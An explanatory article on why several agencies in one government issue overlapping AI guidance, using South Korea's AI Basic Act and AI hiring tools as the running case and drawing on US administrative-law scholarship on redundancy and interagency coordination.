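# Overlapping AI guidance from several agencies within a single government

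## What agency guidance is and how it differs from law

Agency guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of public documents in which government bodies say how people should build or use AI. Unlike laws, these documents create no legal duties of their own. In many countries, a science ministry, a communications regulator, a privacy authority and a human rights body have each written guidance, under names such as principles, standards, guidelines and checklists. The guidance from all four is often aimed at the same firms.

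A company in Seoul that sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants would have many possible customers. Of 396 large South Korean firms that answered a labour ministry survey in 2025, 163 had officially adopted AI tools for personnel work, most often for recruitment, according to Economist Korea's *Now AI is choosing people*. If the company checked what the government expects of it before selling to them, it would find that three public bodies have taken an interest.

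The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, have published a guide to developing trustworthy AI with an edition on hiring, *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024). The two bodies invite developers to use whatever suits their business and refer them to other agencies' booklets on privacy and copyright. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy authority, announced in May 2024 that it would set out employers' responsibility to adequately explain decisions to applicants rejected by an AI, as The Korea Times reported in *Gov't to set up guidelines for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024). The National Human Rights Commission had drawn up guidelines on AI and human rights two years earlier and recommended them to the prime minister and the relevant ministers, according to Cho's *Human Rights Commission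 Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*.

Some of these bodies address developers, while others address employers or ministers. Our company is clearly only a developer, but the privacy authority's advice still reaches it through its customers, because an employer can hardly explain a rejection that the tool's maker cannot explain.

It is hard to tell from the vocabulary how much of this the company has to obey. The Korea Times used both "regulations" and "guidelines" in a single sentence for what the privacy authority was planning, although the two are very different in law.

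### From principles to statute

It is convenient to think of the documents as a ladder, with the vaguest and least binding at the bottom.

AI principles, which are short lists of values, rank lowest among the types of guidance. The national set that South Korea announced in August 2026 has three core values (human dignity, the common good and sustainability) and seven principles, including fairness and transparency. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports that MSIT described the set as a common, nonbinding reference for developers, providers, users, government agencies and civil society. A company that ignores it therefore breaks no rule. Experts in a companion article, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), thought the set was closer to a declaration of values and that its effect would depend on what each sector does with it.

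In a guideline, an agency tells a particular kind of reader what to do. MSIT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* is for operators of high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in fields that the law lists. The ministry states there that the document is not binding, and that it wrote the document because the statute sets out operators' duties only in concept and firms need to know how to carry them out. For example, the statute requires a risk management plan in one line. The guideline covers the plan under eight headings and answers practical questions a small firm might have, such as whether it must create a new department. (It need not. Existing staff can take on the work alongside their other duties, though MSIT recommends that they be independent of the developers.) Firms don't have to follow this advice, but they do have to meet the statutory duty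 behind it, so a firm that takes a different approach should be ready to show that its approach also satisfies the statute. This does not apply to guidelines with no statute behind them.

Checklists turn guidelines into questions that a firm answers about itself. The TTA's guide includes questions about whether the firm has analysed the risks that could arise over the system's whole life and whether it records where its data came from. The privacy authority also has a self-checklist, with a flowchart for processing personal information lawfully, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A bad answer carries no penalty in itself, although it may indicate a breach of some law.

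South Korea also uses ministerial notices, which don't fit neatly into either guidance or law. Under Article 34 of the country's AI Basic Act, the science minister may set out measures for operators in a notice and "recommend" that they comply. The notice is nonetheless worded like law, with provisions that operators "must" establish a risk management policy and an organisation to run it. Someone who read only the notice would overestimate its legal force. The Act requires operators to have a plan, but the notice's details on what the plan should contain are only recommendations.

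Unlike guidance, final regulations in the United States have the same force as a statute, as Straughter and Carley (2021) note in *Towards a network theory of regulatory burden*. The nearest Korean equivalent is the presidential decree. Under the decree that accompanies the AI Basic Act, an operator of high-impact AI must post the main points of its risk management plan at its premises or on its website, along with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. It must also keep evidence of its measures for five years.

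The statute, the AI Basic Act, ranks highest. It has been in force since 22 January 2026 and is a framework act, a kind of law that sets the aims and institutions for a whole policy field. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the act covers providers of high-impact AI in areas such as recruitment and loan screening, so it applies to our company. Article 34 requires the company to manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all of this.

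Some statutory duties are also softly worded. Article 35 requires operators only to "endeavour" to assess a product's effect on fundamental rights before they offer it, according to MSIT's assessment guideline (*인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인*, 2026). Operators still have a commercial incentive to do the assessment, because public bodies that want high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been through it.

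The penalties are also mild. A firm that breaches the high-impact rules faces a fine of up to 30 million won only if it then disobeys a corrective order from MSIT, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The US International Trade Administration reports that, for at least a year from 2026, the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. For now, binding law and non-binding guidance therefore differ much less in practice than they do legally.

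### Who issues guidance

A document's weight also depends on the other powers and duties of the agency that issued it. A ministry is part of the government of the day, drafts decrees and notices, and often has to promote an industry as well as regulate it. MSIT has both roles, since the AI Basic Act is meant to raise national competitiveness as well as public trust. MSIT advises the hiring company and can later order it to correct a breach.

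An independent regulator is partly separate from ministers and enforces its own statute. South Korea's PIPC enforces the Personal Information Protection Act, and in August 2025 it issued guidelines on how the act applies to generative AI. Firms have good reason to read such guidance closely, because the regulator that issues it will later decide whether they have broken the law. The country's communications regulator is also writing AI guidance, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

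A national human rights institution is an independent state body that monitors human rights and advises the government but usually cannot compel action. According to the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of such institutions, South Korea's National Human Rights Commission issues policy recommendations, investigates discrimination and monitors how the country carries out human rights treaties. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can petition the Commission, but its AI guidelines depend on ministers to put them into effect.

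The last kind of body is a council under the president or prime minister, whose usual job is to get the other bodies to agree. These councils generally direct agencies rather than firms. In South Korea, however, the Act provides a legal basis for what the International Trade Administration calls a national AI "control tower", and Article 34 also allows the council to add to the safety measures that operators of high-impact AI must take.

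The name on a guide's cover can mislead readers about the guide's authority. The National Information Society Agency, which is neither a ministry nor a regulator, published a set of enforcement guides on the day the Act took effect. To judge how seriously to take such a guide, a reader needs to know which body backs it and what that body can order.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The most widely used terms for describing how agencies' work on the same subject relates come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines the three terms in its title. The right-hand column below applies them to the hiring tool.

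| Term | GAO's definition | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service | Three bodies each deal with AI in hiring |
| Overlap | Several agencies or programmes have similar goals, similar activities or similar beneficiaries | Two of them advise the same employer on explaining a rejection |
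| Duplication | Two or more agencies or programmes do the same thing for the same beneficiaries | Two of them ask that employer for the same explanation, on separate forms |

GAO treats fragmentation, overlap and duplication as a continuum because the first two can be early signs of the third. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it repeats that having several agencies in one field may be appropriate where the work is complex or large. It attributes the harms, which are public confusion and unnecessary costs for the agencies, to poor management.

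GAO meant its terms for public services, so they need some adjustment to fit rules and advice. Straughter and Carley apply them to regulation and drop the clause about room for improvement from the definition of fragmentation, so the term no longer implies a problem. They also distinguish horizontal overlap, among agencies at one level of government, from vertical overlap, between national, state and local agencies. The Korean case is horizontal. For guidance, overlap is most usefully defined as two or more agencies addressing the same conduct by the same people.

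In its assessment guideline, MSIT concedes that some questions in its AI assessment overlap with those in the privacy authority's assessment. It sees no direct duplication for businesses, because the privacy assessment applies to public institutions and the AI assessment to private operators. But the Act's definition of an AI operator includes state bodies, so a public agency that offers a high-impact AI service could end up doing both assessments.

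### Two kinds of inconsistency

Agencies that address the same conduct may also ask for different things. Sometimes nobody could satisfy both of them. Suppose that one agency told employers to erase everything about a rejected applicant within a month, while another told them to keep the full file for five years in case of a complaint. An employer would have to choose whom to disobey. (Even here there may be a way out, if the second agency would accept a file with the names removed.)

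Far more often, a firm can meet both demands but has to use different forms, definitions or tests for each. The best-documented examples come from American cybersecurity rules, which are binding regulations and not guidance. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counts 117 of them from 37 agencies. Forty-eight require firms to report security incidents, including 15 in finance from eight bodies. The reporting rules can differ in what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, how soon the report is due and what it must contain. A bank can comply with all the rules that apply to it by filing several reports on one break-in. GAO calls such rules "potentially duplicative or conflicting", but it sorted them by the type of report they require and did not test whether any two were impossible to obey together.

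Even these milder differences create extra work. GAO found that 49 to 79 percent of the cybersecurity requirements that selected federal agencies place on state governments had conflicting parameters. Slightly more than half of the state officials surveyed reported a great or very great increase in the time and staff hours needed to deal with the conflicts.

Definitions cause the same trouble in Korea. The AI Basic Act is about "fundamental rights", which MSIT's assessment guideline takes to mean rights under the constitution. The Human Rights Commission works with "human rights", which in its founding statute also include rights from ordinary legislation, ratified treaties and customary international law. A company that has checked its hiring tool against only constitutional rights still has to check it against these other rights. MSIT's own documents also differ. Human dignity is the first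 core value in the national principles of August 2026, but in the assessment guideline the ministry advises assessors that dignity is not useful as a separate item, because in constitutional law it only supplements more specific rights. The company can follow both documents, but it needs more than one analysis to do so.

### Conflict, convergence or neglect

Once several agencies have published, their documents may conflict, they may converge, or people may simply ignore them. Each outcome leaves different traces.

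Two passages of guidance conflict in the strict sense when they address the same people about the same conduct at the same time, and following one means failing to follow the other. An agency penalising what another had advised would be strong evidence of such a conflict. Complaints about burden are weaker evidence, because firms complain just as much about filling in the same form twice. Differing definitions, differing deadlines or a count of staff hours can show the milder kind of inconsistency.

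Convergence means that separate documents come to say the same thing, through copying, merger or instruction from a higher authority. Shared wording is weak evidence of convergence in general principles, since hardly any agency opposes fairness. It is stronger evidence in detailed guidance, where agencies have to say what fairness requires of a hiring tool and how to test for it. Dates and cross-references also show which agency took what from another. MSIT's operator guideline is unusually explicit about its sources, matching each duty to passages in the TTA's guide, an American risk framework and the European Union's AI Act. It also notes that the TTA built its guide on the government's earlier ethics standards. Other signs of convergence are the withdrawal of an older document in favour of a joint one, and deemed compliance, a rule that treats meeting one law's requirement as meeting a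 similar requirement in another.

Neglect is the hardest outcome to establish because people who ignore guidance rarely say so. Clues include later official papers that do not mention the guidance, and surveys in which firms have not heard of it or have changed nothing because of it. A firm's conduct is weaker evidence, since a firm may behave well for unrelated reasons, and one that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may fail to follow the rule without having ignored it. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports that a lawyer at a Seoul event in November 2026 complained that it was still unclear who owed which duties under the AI Basic Act. Neglect can also occur alongside agreement among agencies, when they fully align their principles but the firms they had in mind carry on as before.

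## Why several agencies write about the same subject

Most agencies that advise the public about AI had their responsibilities before the technology arrived, and AI falls under several of those responsibilities at once. Governments seldom decide that several agencies should give this advice. The Korean hiring tool is software, which is a science ministry's business. It uses personal data, which a privacy authority protects, and it may treat applicants unfairly, which a human rights commission investigates. All three bodies could take an interest in it under their existing responsibilities.

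Inventions before AI have also fallen under more than one agency. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price set now, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities such as shares. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), a legal study of how American agencies divide their work, reports that both agencies claimed jurisdiction over futures on securities. Court rulings can also create overlap. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over greenhouse gases. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend mainly on how much fuel it burns, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already set fuel economy standards, so the two agencies now had authority over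 nearly the same thing. Freeman and Rossi think that shared authority often builds up piecemeal like this. The result may be an arrangement that no legislator would have voted for as a whole, even if legislators voted for each part.

Firms can use AI in almost any activity. An agency that oversees lending also oversees lending done with AI, and the same is true for medicine, transport and schools. As AI spreads to new uses, more agencies have a reasonable claim to give advice about it.

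### Why legislatures divide authority

Legislatures also divide authority on purpose. The average American law delegates power to almost three executive agencies and contains about 2.5 clauses that give more than one body authority over the same regulatory activity. The figures come from Farhang and Yaver (2016), as quoted in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of how agencies make policy together.

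Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations. Each committee in Congress oversees particular agencies and wants them to have a share of any new programme. Its members can then claim credit for what their own agencies do well and blame other agencies for the rest. Some lawmakers want the expertise of more than one agency. Others may want to make it more expensive for an industry to win over its regulators, since it would have to lobby several agencies.

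Dividing authority can also be the only way to get a law passed. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president disagree about two things: how strictly to protect the environment and how far to shield established car makers. Each has a favourite combination and will accept any policy that is closer to it than the current situation is. If either the environment agency or the transport agency had sole charge, it would choose a policy that at least one of the three finds worse than the current situation. If the two agencies share the power, they will probably have to settle somewhere in between, and part of that range is acceptable to all three. Freeman and Rossi, who borrow this model from political science, use it to explain why lawmakers might prefer two agencies to one, but caution that it does not predict where the agencies will settle.

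Lawmakers could strike the same bargain over AI, with an industry ministry in place of the transport agency and a privacy or rights body in place of the environment agency. If they could not agree on how to weigh innovation against protection, they would pass their disagreement on to the agencies. The two agencies would then probably issue guidance with different emphases because of that disagreement, rather than because of poor communication between officials.

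### Why agencies publish early

Agencies have their own reasons to publish guidance, and to publish it first. They resist attempts to shrink their authority and fight for larger budgets, as Freeman and Rossi observe, and the groups they serve support them. An agency that already has a guide, specialists and firms that call it for advice is well placed when the legislature later chooses a lead agency.

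According to Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey expected American agencies to claim territory if courts divided shared fields into separate jurisdictions. Part of what they could gain was *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an American agency now has less to gain in court by claiming a subject first. It could still gain staff, money and influence over later laws.

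It is difficult to prove that an agency published for this reason. Firms may have been asking for advice, and the publication date alone would not show which reason applied. A guide asserting that the agency's existing statute already covers AI would be better evidence, especially if it came out while the legislature was deciding who should be in charge.

### Why guidance multiplies faster than rules

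An agency can make a binding rule only where a statute gives it the power to do so, but it rarely needs such power to offer advice. Guidance can therefore come from bodies that cannot make binding rules, such as a standards association or most human rights commissions.

Guidance also goes through a lighter procedure than rules do. An American agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a draft, invite public comment and be ready to defend the result in court. Executive agencies must also send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews regulations and circulates drafts to other agencies. Rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year need a detailed cost-benefit analysis. The executive order behind this review, as Freeman and Rossi quote it, defined a regulation as a statement that an agency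 intends to have the force of law. Ordinary guidance fell outside that definition, and it does not require public comment either.

The lighter procedure for guidance saves time, but it also removes chances for officials to notice conflicts. When OIRA circulates a draft rule, another agency can object before the public sees it, but agencies don't have to show draft guidance to anyone.

Mistakes cost less too. An agency that regrets a rule needs a second round of public comment to change it, unless Congress steps in, whereas it can take a guide off its website in an afternoon. It therefore risks little by publishing before it knows much. All this gives good reason to expect guidance to arrive first and in larger numbers when a subject is new, although procedure alone cannot tell us how much larger. (Heavy procedure does not stop rules altogether. American agencies issued 3,572 of them in 2010.)

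### Redundancy as a safeguard

The best-known defence of having several agencies do similar work is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with a flight that landed safely although something was wrong with the rudder. The pilot told Landau afterwards that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system", and this is why people can rely on it.

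Administrative reformers of Landau's time wanted no two government units to have the same task. Landau replied by citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. Reliability rises much faster than the number of spares, so the cost can be manageable, according to passages in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk.

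Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes another of Landau's arguments, that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Managers who settle on one solution too soon act as if they know something they do not, and the money they save is a false economy. The blog's own example is rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million for an average launch and had no way to tell that this was too much until a second company, SpaceX, offered launches to low orbit for less than $100 million.

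AI guidance is more like the rockets than the rudder. If two agencies work separately and give different advice on how an employer should test a hiring tool, a reader can see that at least one of them needs to defend its advice. With a single national guide, the reader would have nothing to compare it with. Landau's argument therefore supports having several documents in the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which advice is right, and counts against merging them quickly.

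### The arithmetic of a second agency

A second agency examining the same AI product can reduce the chance that a hazard goes unnoticed. Suppose each agency misses a real hazard one time in ten. If their failures are independent, meaning that one agency's miss makes the other's no more likely, both miss the hazard 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, or one time in a hundred. Jonathan Bendor made the same calculation for a car with two separate braking circuits in *Parallel Systems* (1985), according to the website Farnam Street. A third circuit would reduce the risk to one in a thousand.

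Agencies can also object to harmless products. If two agencies each do so one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, neither objects in 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). In the other 19 percent, the firm receives at least one mistaken objection.

| Agencies looking at the product | All of them miss a real hazard | At least one objects to a harmless product |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
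| Two, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, where the second always copies the first | 10% | 10% |

Whether a second agency is worth having depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are hazardous, and one agency misses 10 of them and wrongly objects to 90 of the 900 harmless products. Adding a second, independent agency with the same error rates would reduce the missed hazards to 1 but raise the wrong objections to 171. The second agency would therefore catch nine more hazards and wrongly object to 81 more harmless products. Leaving aside its budget, that is worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than nine times as bad as a wrong objection, which is probably true for a tool that helps doctors choose a drug dose but probably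 not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

Wrong objections also matter less when the agencies are only giving advice, because a firm can disagree with a mistaken guide and carry on. If the firm needs all three agencies' approval, the 27.1 percent in the table becomes the share of harmless products that never reach the market.

### What copying does to the calculation

As the last row of the table shows, a second agency that copies the first misses whatever the first one missed, so its document gives the public no extra protection. Copying also adds no false alarms, which may be why everyone involved is comfortable with it.

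Engineers call this problem common cause failure. According to the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, spare parts don't help when a single event disables all of them at once, so redundancy cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of such an event.

When AI guidance from several agencies misses the same hazard, the agencies probably worked from the same list. Agencies in many countries draw on the same few international texts, such as the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. MSIT's operator guideline draws on American and European texts. Suppose the shared list omits 5 percent of hazards, and each agency misses 10 percent overall because it also makes its own separate mistakes in applying the list. Two agencies would then both miss about 5.3 percent of hazards, and three would all miss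 about 5.0 percent. Adding more agencies could not bring the figure below 5 percent, because none of them would look for hazards missing from the list.

Shared lists make it easier for a firm to satisfy every agency, and agencies that start from the same list can still judge a particular product independently. But if ten guides are based on one list, their agreement is poor evidence that the list is complete. The benefit that Landau described is more likely if at least one agency starts from something else, such as the complaints it has received.

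The calculation also assumes that the agencies are looking for the same hazard. A privacy authority that examines a hiring tool for leaks of personal data adds little to the search for racial bias. If each agency looks for a different kind of hazard, only one agency is looking for each kind, and the chance of a miss stays at 10 percent.

### When each agency waits for another

A second agency may also change how hard the first one works. If each relaxes because it trusts the other to catch mistakes, and the share of hazards it misses rises from 10 percent to about 32 percent, the two together will miss one hazard in ten, the same as one diligent agency working alone.

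The legal scholar William Buzbee argues in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) that a problem several agencies could address may go unregulated. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Shared jurisdiction leads to neglect instead, because an agency that acts bears the expense and political risk alone, while no agency is blamed for leaving the problem to the others. People who want action also do not know which agency to press for it.

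Gaps and overlap can exist together, as they did in American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Five federal agencies regulated different parts of the financial sector. Freeman and Rossi report that critics called the system duplicative, and also inadequate because it left some nonbank financial institutions unregulated. Freeman and Rossi also cite a 2011 study by Jason Marisam, who argued that the most common result of giving two agencies the same job is that one leaves it to the other.

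Agencies have hardly waited to publish guidance on AI, since a guide costs little and brings the agency some attention. Buzbee's reasoning applies better to the expensive work that comes afterwards, such as testing products, investigating complaints and taking firms to court. His theory predicts many documents about AI in hiring and few inspections of hiring tools. Testing this would require counting what agencies did after they published.

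### When agencies compete

Jacob Gersen, another legal scholar, was more hopeful about shared authority. His *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) treats the assignment of jurisdiction as a way for a legislature to influence agencies. Overlap can make agencies compete productively, a point for which Freeman and Rossi cite him. Agencies that want the leading role have a reason to gather information, develop expertise, and point out each other's failures, which saves the legislature some of the work of monitoring them. "Underlap" is the opposite case, in which no agency clearly has the authority.

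How agencies share authority also matters. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, an article on the American financial reforms of 2010, Gersen (2014) discusses schemes he labels "Either-Or Enforcement" and "Mother-May-I", the latter after a children's game in which players must ask permission before taking a step. Agencies have a reason to act first when each can act alone, and to negotiate when one needs another's permission.

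Gersen's and Buzbee's views fit different incentives, though they seem to contradict each other. An agency will race to act if the first to do so gets most of the credit, but it will wait if the first gets most of the bills. For AI guidance, Gersen's reasoning suggests that agencies will publish quickly and try to improve on each other's work, provided that somebody rewards the better document, as a legislature might when choosing a lead agency. If the legislature rewards only the earliest or longest document, agencies will compete on speed or length instead of quality.

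### Coordination in shared regulatory space

Freeman and Rossi think the argument over redundancy uses the wrong word, because "redundant" suggests that two agencies are doing literally the same thing, which seldom happens. Even the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, have different powers. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the FTC mostly seeks orders about future conduct.

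The term "shared regulatory space" covers several arrangements that look quite unlike competition law. Fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, each with its own products or tasks. On the Mexican border, customs officers, park managers and wildlife officials carry out different missions on the same land. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land may need consent from several agencies, any of which can stop the project. AI in hiring is most like the border case, since the agencies involved have different purposes and their work overlaps only because they deal with the same product.

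Freeman and Rossi see coordination as the main problem in all these cases. They think the number of agencies matters less than whether someone has given them a way to work together and a reason to use it. For AI guidance, this would mean that five agencies with a working procedure could produce more consistent documents than two agencies without one. Freeman and Rossi sort the available coordination tools into four groups.

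**Duties to consult.** A statute can require one agency to consult another before it acts. In the American examples, the consulted agency's power ranges from making a suggestion to vetoing the action.

| Form of consultation | What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Nothing, but it may ask | EPA, when registering a pesticide |
| Mandatory | Ask, and then decide for itself | Any federal agency whose project might endanger a protected species |
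| Public response | Publish the other agency's comments with its own reply | EPA, when making pesticide rules on which the agriculture or health secretary has commented |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with a legal duty, and publish its findings | The energy regulator, when licensing hydropower |
| Concurrence | Obtain the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, when making rules on coal mining waste |

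Consultation gives an agency access to knowledge it lacks or would prefer to ignore, while leaving every agency independent. Weak forms of consultation are easy to ignore and hard for outsiders to observe, while strong forms take more staff time and can end in deadlock. Consultation that is legally only advisory can also be hard to disregard. An agency that ignores the wildlife agencies' opinions on protected species, for example, risks penalties and defeat in court, so those opinions can work as a veto in practice. For AI guidance, a duty to publish a reply seems a sensible middle course. A science ministry could reject the privacy authority's objections, but it would have to explain why publicly.

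**Interagency agreements.** Agencies often sign a memorandum of understanding, a short document that resembles a contract but that courts generally won't enforce. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC agreed that only one of them would normally take action against a given party over prescription drug advertising. Agencies can make such agreements at little expense and without waiting for the legislature, but the agreements can fail. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land, and nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to deal with one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies signed a new memorandum with different lead agencies, clear deadlines and a single shared record. The need for a second attempt is fair evidence that a signature alone changes little. Many agreements are also unpublished,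 so a firm may not know that two agencies have divided its field between them.

In **joint policymaking**, the agencies write one text together. Freeman and Rossi's main example is the set of standards for new cars that EPA and NHTSA finished in 2010. Car makers had been facing fuel economy standards from NHTSA, greenhouse gas standards from EPA and a further set from California. The two federal agencies used different models to estimate costs, and NHTSA, unlike EPA, could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of complying. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and agreed on common inputs for the models, a single set of reports and tests, and a temporary alternative for small manufacturers that were used to paying the fines. Each agency kept its own model, so neither gave up its independent judgement.

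Joint rulemaking has spared manufacturers a good deal of trouble, but it takes so much work that agencies seldom use it. Only 3.9 percent of American federal rules in 2010 were joint. Joint guidance is easier because agencies can skip the formal rulemaking procedure. That same year, the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint merger guidelines, telling companies what both enforcers would look for. Japan's ministries also chose joint guidance when they combined their AI guidelines.

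Under presidential management, a president can order agencies to work together, set them a deadline, create a council or use OIRA's review to find conflicts between draft rules. The main advantage is that someone can settle disputes between agencies. Freeman and Rossi concede that other coordination tools work best where agencies already expect to gain from cooperating, and that serious disputes need an arbiter. South Korea's presidential AI council and the United States' presidential directions on AI are both examples of presidential management.

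But central control has limits. Presidents have less power over independent agencies, and regulatory review happens so late that an agency may have already decided what to do. Freeman and Rossi were not sure that OIRA spent much effort on coordination. A president's priorities also lapse when the president leaves office. Congress can make coordination more permanent by putting it in a statute, but *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah 2018) warns that this may make it less clear who is accountable and insulate agencies from the president who is supposed to direct them.

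Most policymaking between American agencies is voluntary rather than imposed from above, according to research by Saito (2020) that also appears in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. The agencies' choice of tool then depends on how much work they are willing to take on. According to the law site Jotwell's review of Freeman and Rossi's article, more binding and more open tools make it easier to hold agencies to their purpose, but they make each decision take more work. A joint rule suits a field in which firms need certainty for years. AI guidance changes too often for that, so consultation and joint guidance are more natural candidates.

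### Whether merging the agencies would solve the problem

Freeman and Rossi accept that some agency mergers make sense, but do not think merging can be the general answer to overlap. Biber (2012), replying to them, sees the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up as a permanent problem of government.

Two of the reasons for this overlap are political. Congressional committees, officials and interest groups defend existing agencies, so Congress left the CFTC and the SEC separate even after the financial crisis. A president also cannot carry out a large reorganisation without Congress.

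Their third reason is that, after a merger, officials who used to disagree as members of different agencies may just disagree as members of different divisions. The main evidence is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 from activities spread over more than forty agencies. Disputes over jurisdiction continued. In 2009 GAO found that the arrangements for drug investigations could lead to duplicated work and even put officers in danger.

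This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the drug disputes were between the new department and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which belongs to the Justice Department and was never part of the merger. They show that a merged department can still have disputes with agencies outside it, which is important, but not that the units inside it kept quarrelling as before. Freeman and Rossi also do not compare the number of disputes before and after 2002. Unlike separate agencies, the units of a merged department have a single head who can settle their arguments, and Freeman and Rossi themselves say that serious disputes require an arbiter.

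Their argument is stronger as a warning about what a merger can destroy. When two agencies that check each other's work merge, only one view remains, and the chance of missing a hazard in the earlier calculation rises from 1 percent back to 10 percent. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, make a related criticism of how Congress restructured the American bank regulators. Whether agencies' powers overlap is a separate question from whether the agencies coordinate, and reformers who confuse the two may abolish a useful overlap when the real problem was a lack of coordination.

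Merging guidance is much easier than merging agencies because no committee loses jurisdiction and no official loses a job, which removes most of the political objections. But each ministry that signs a joint guide keeps its own mandate and staff, and it can publish another guide the following year.

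## South Korea's separate sets of AI principles, 2018 to 2025

At least eight South Korean public bodies issued principles, guidelines or checklists for AI between 2018 and 2025. They were MSIT, the communications and privacy regulators, the financial authority, the Human Rights Commission, and the ministries for industry, education and the interior. Most of the documents used the same few terms, but they differed much more over who should act on those terms and whether firms could do so unsupervised.

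### The first two lists

South Korea's first official AI principles grew out of a plan for the digital economy. In December 2016 a group of ministries led by MSIT set out how the country should move to an "intelligent information society", and they listed an ethical and legal framework among the main tasks. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, trace what followed. In 2018 MSIT, the National Information Society Agency and a body called the Information Culture Forum published a charter and a set of ethics guidelines with four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency, or PACT for short. The guidelines gave developers, providers and users alike the job of carrying them out. (The government had drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 but never adopted it.)

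The content of the PACT principles was later written into law in Article 62 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation. Two Korean digital rights groups searched the act for rules on AI in government and found mostly general duties to promote the technology and protect information (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*). Article 60 allows the science minister to set minimum safety measures, including ways to shut a system down in an emergency, but as far as the groups could tell, no minister had announced any.

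The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, published its own set of seven principles, "Principles for a User-centred Intelligent Information Society", in 2019. It wrote them with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state-funded research institute.

KISDI announced the 2020 AI Ethics Standards jointly with MSIT, helped the ministry write self-checklists in 2023, and worked with it again on the national principles of August 2026, according to Money Today (2026). If a regulator and a ministry use similar wording, one likely reason is that they hired the same institute.

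### The government-wide standards of 2020

In December 2019 a national AI strategy called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms, but did not specify their content. An expert group then compared existing principles from Korea and abroad. Park and colleagues describe a year of gathering opinions from stakeholders, though the general public had much less time to review the draft itself. Jo reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that MSIT released the draft on 27 November 2020, planned a hearing for 7 December and accepted comments by email until 15 December. On 23 December the final version went before the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which coordinated AI policy at the time.

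The standards have three basic principles: respect for human dignity, the common good of society and the proper use of technology. Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* lists the ten accompanying requirements: transparency, safety, accountability, data management, solidarity, publicness, non-infringement, respect for diversity, and the protection of privacy and of human rights. "Non-infringement" means not using AI to harm people directly, and "respect for diversity" means minimizing bias and discrimination by gender, age, region or race. "Safety" includes letting users control a system that goes wrong, so it covers controllability, and the other three PACT principles appear in the list by name.

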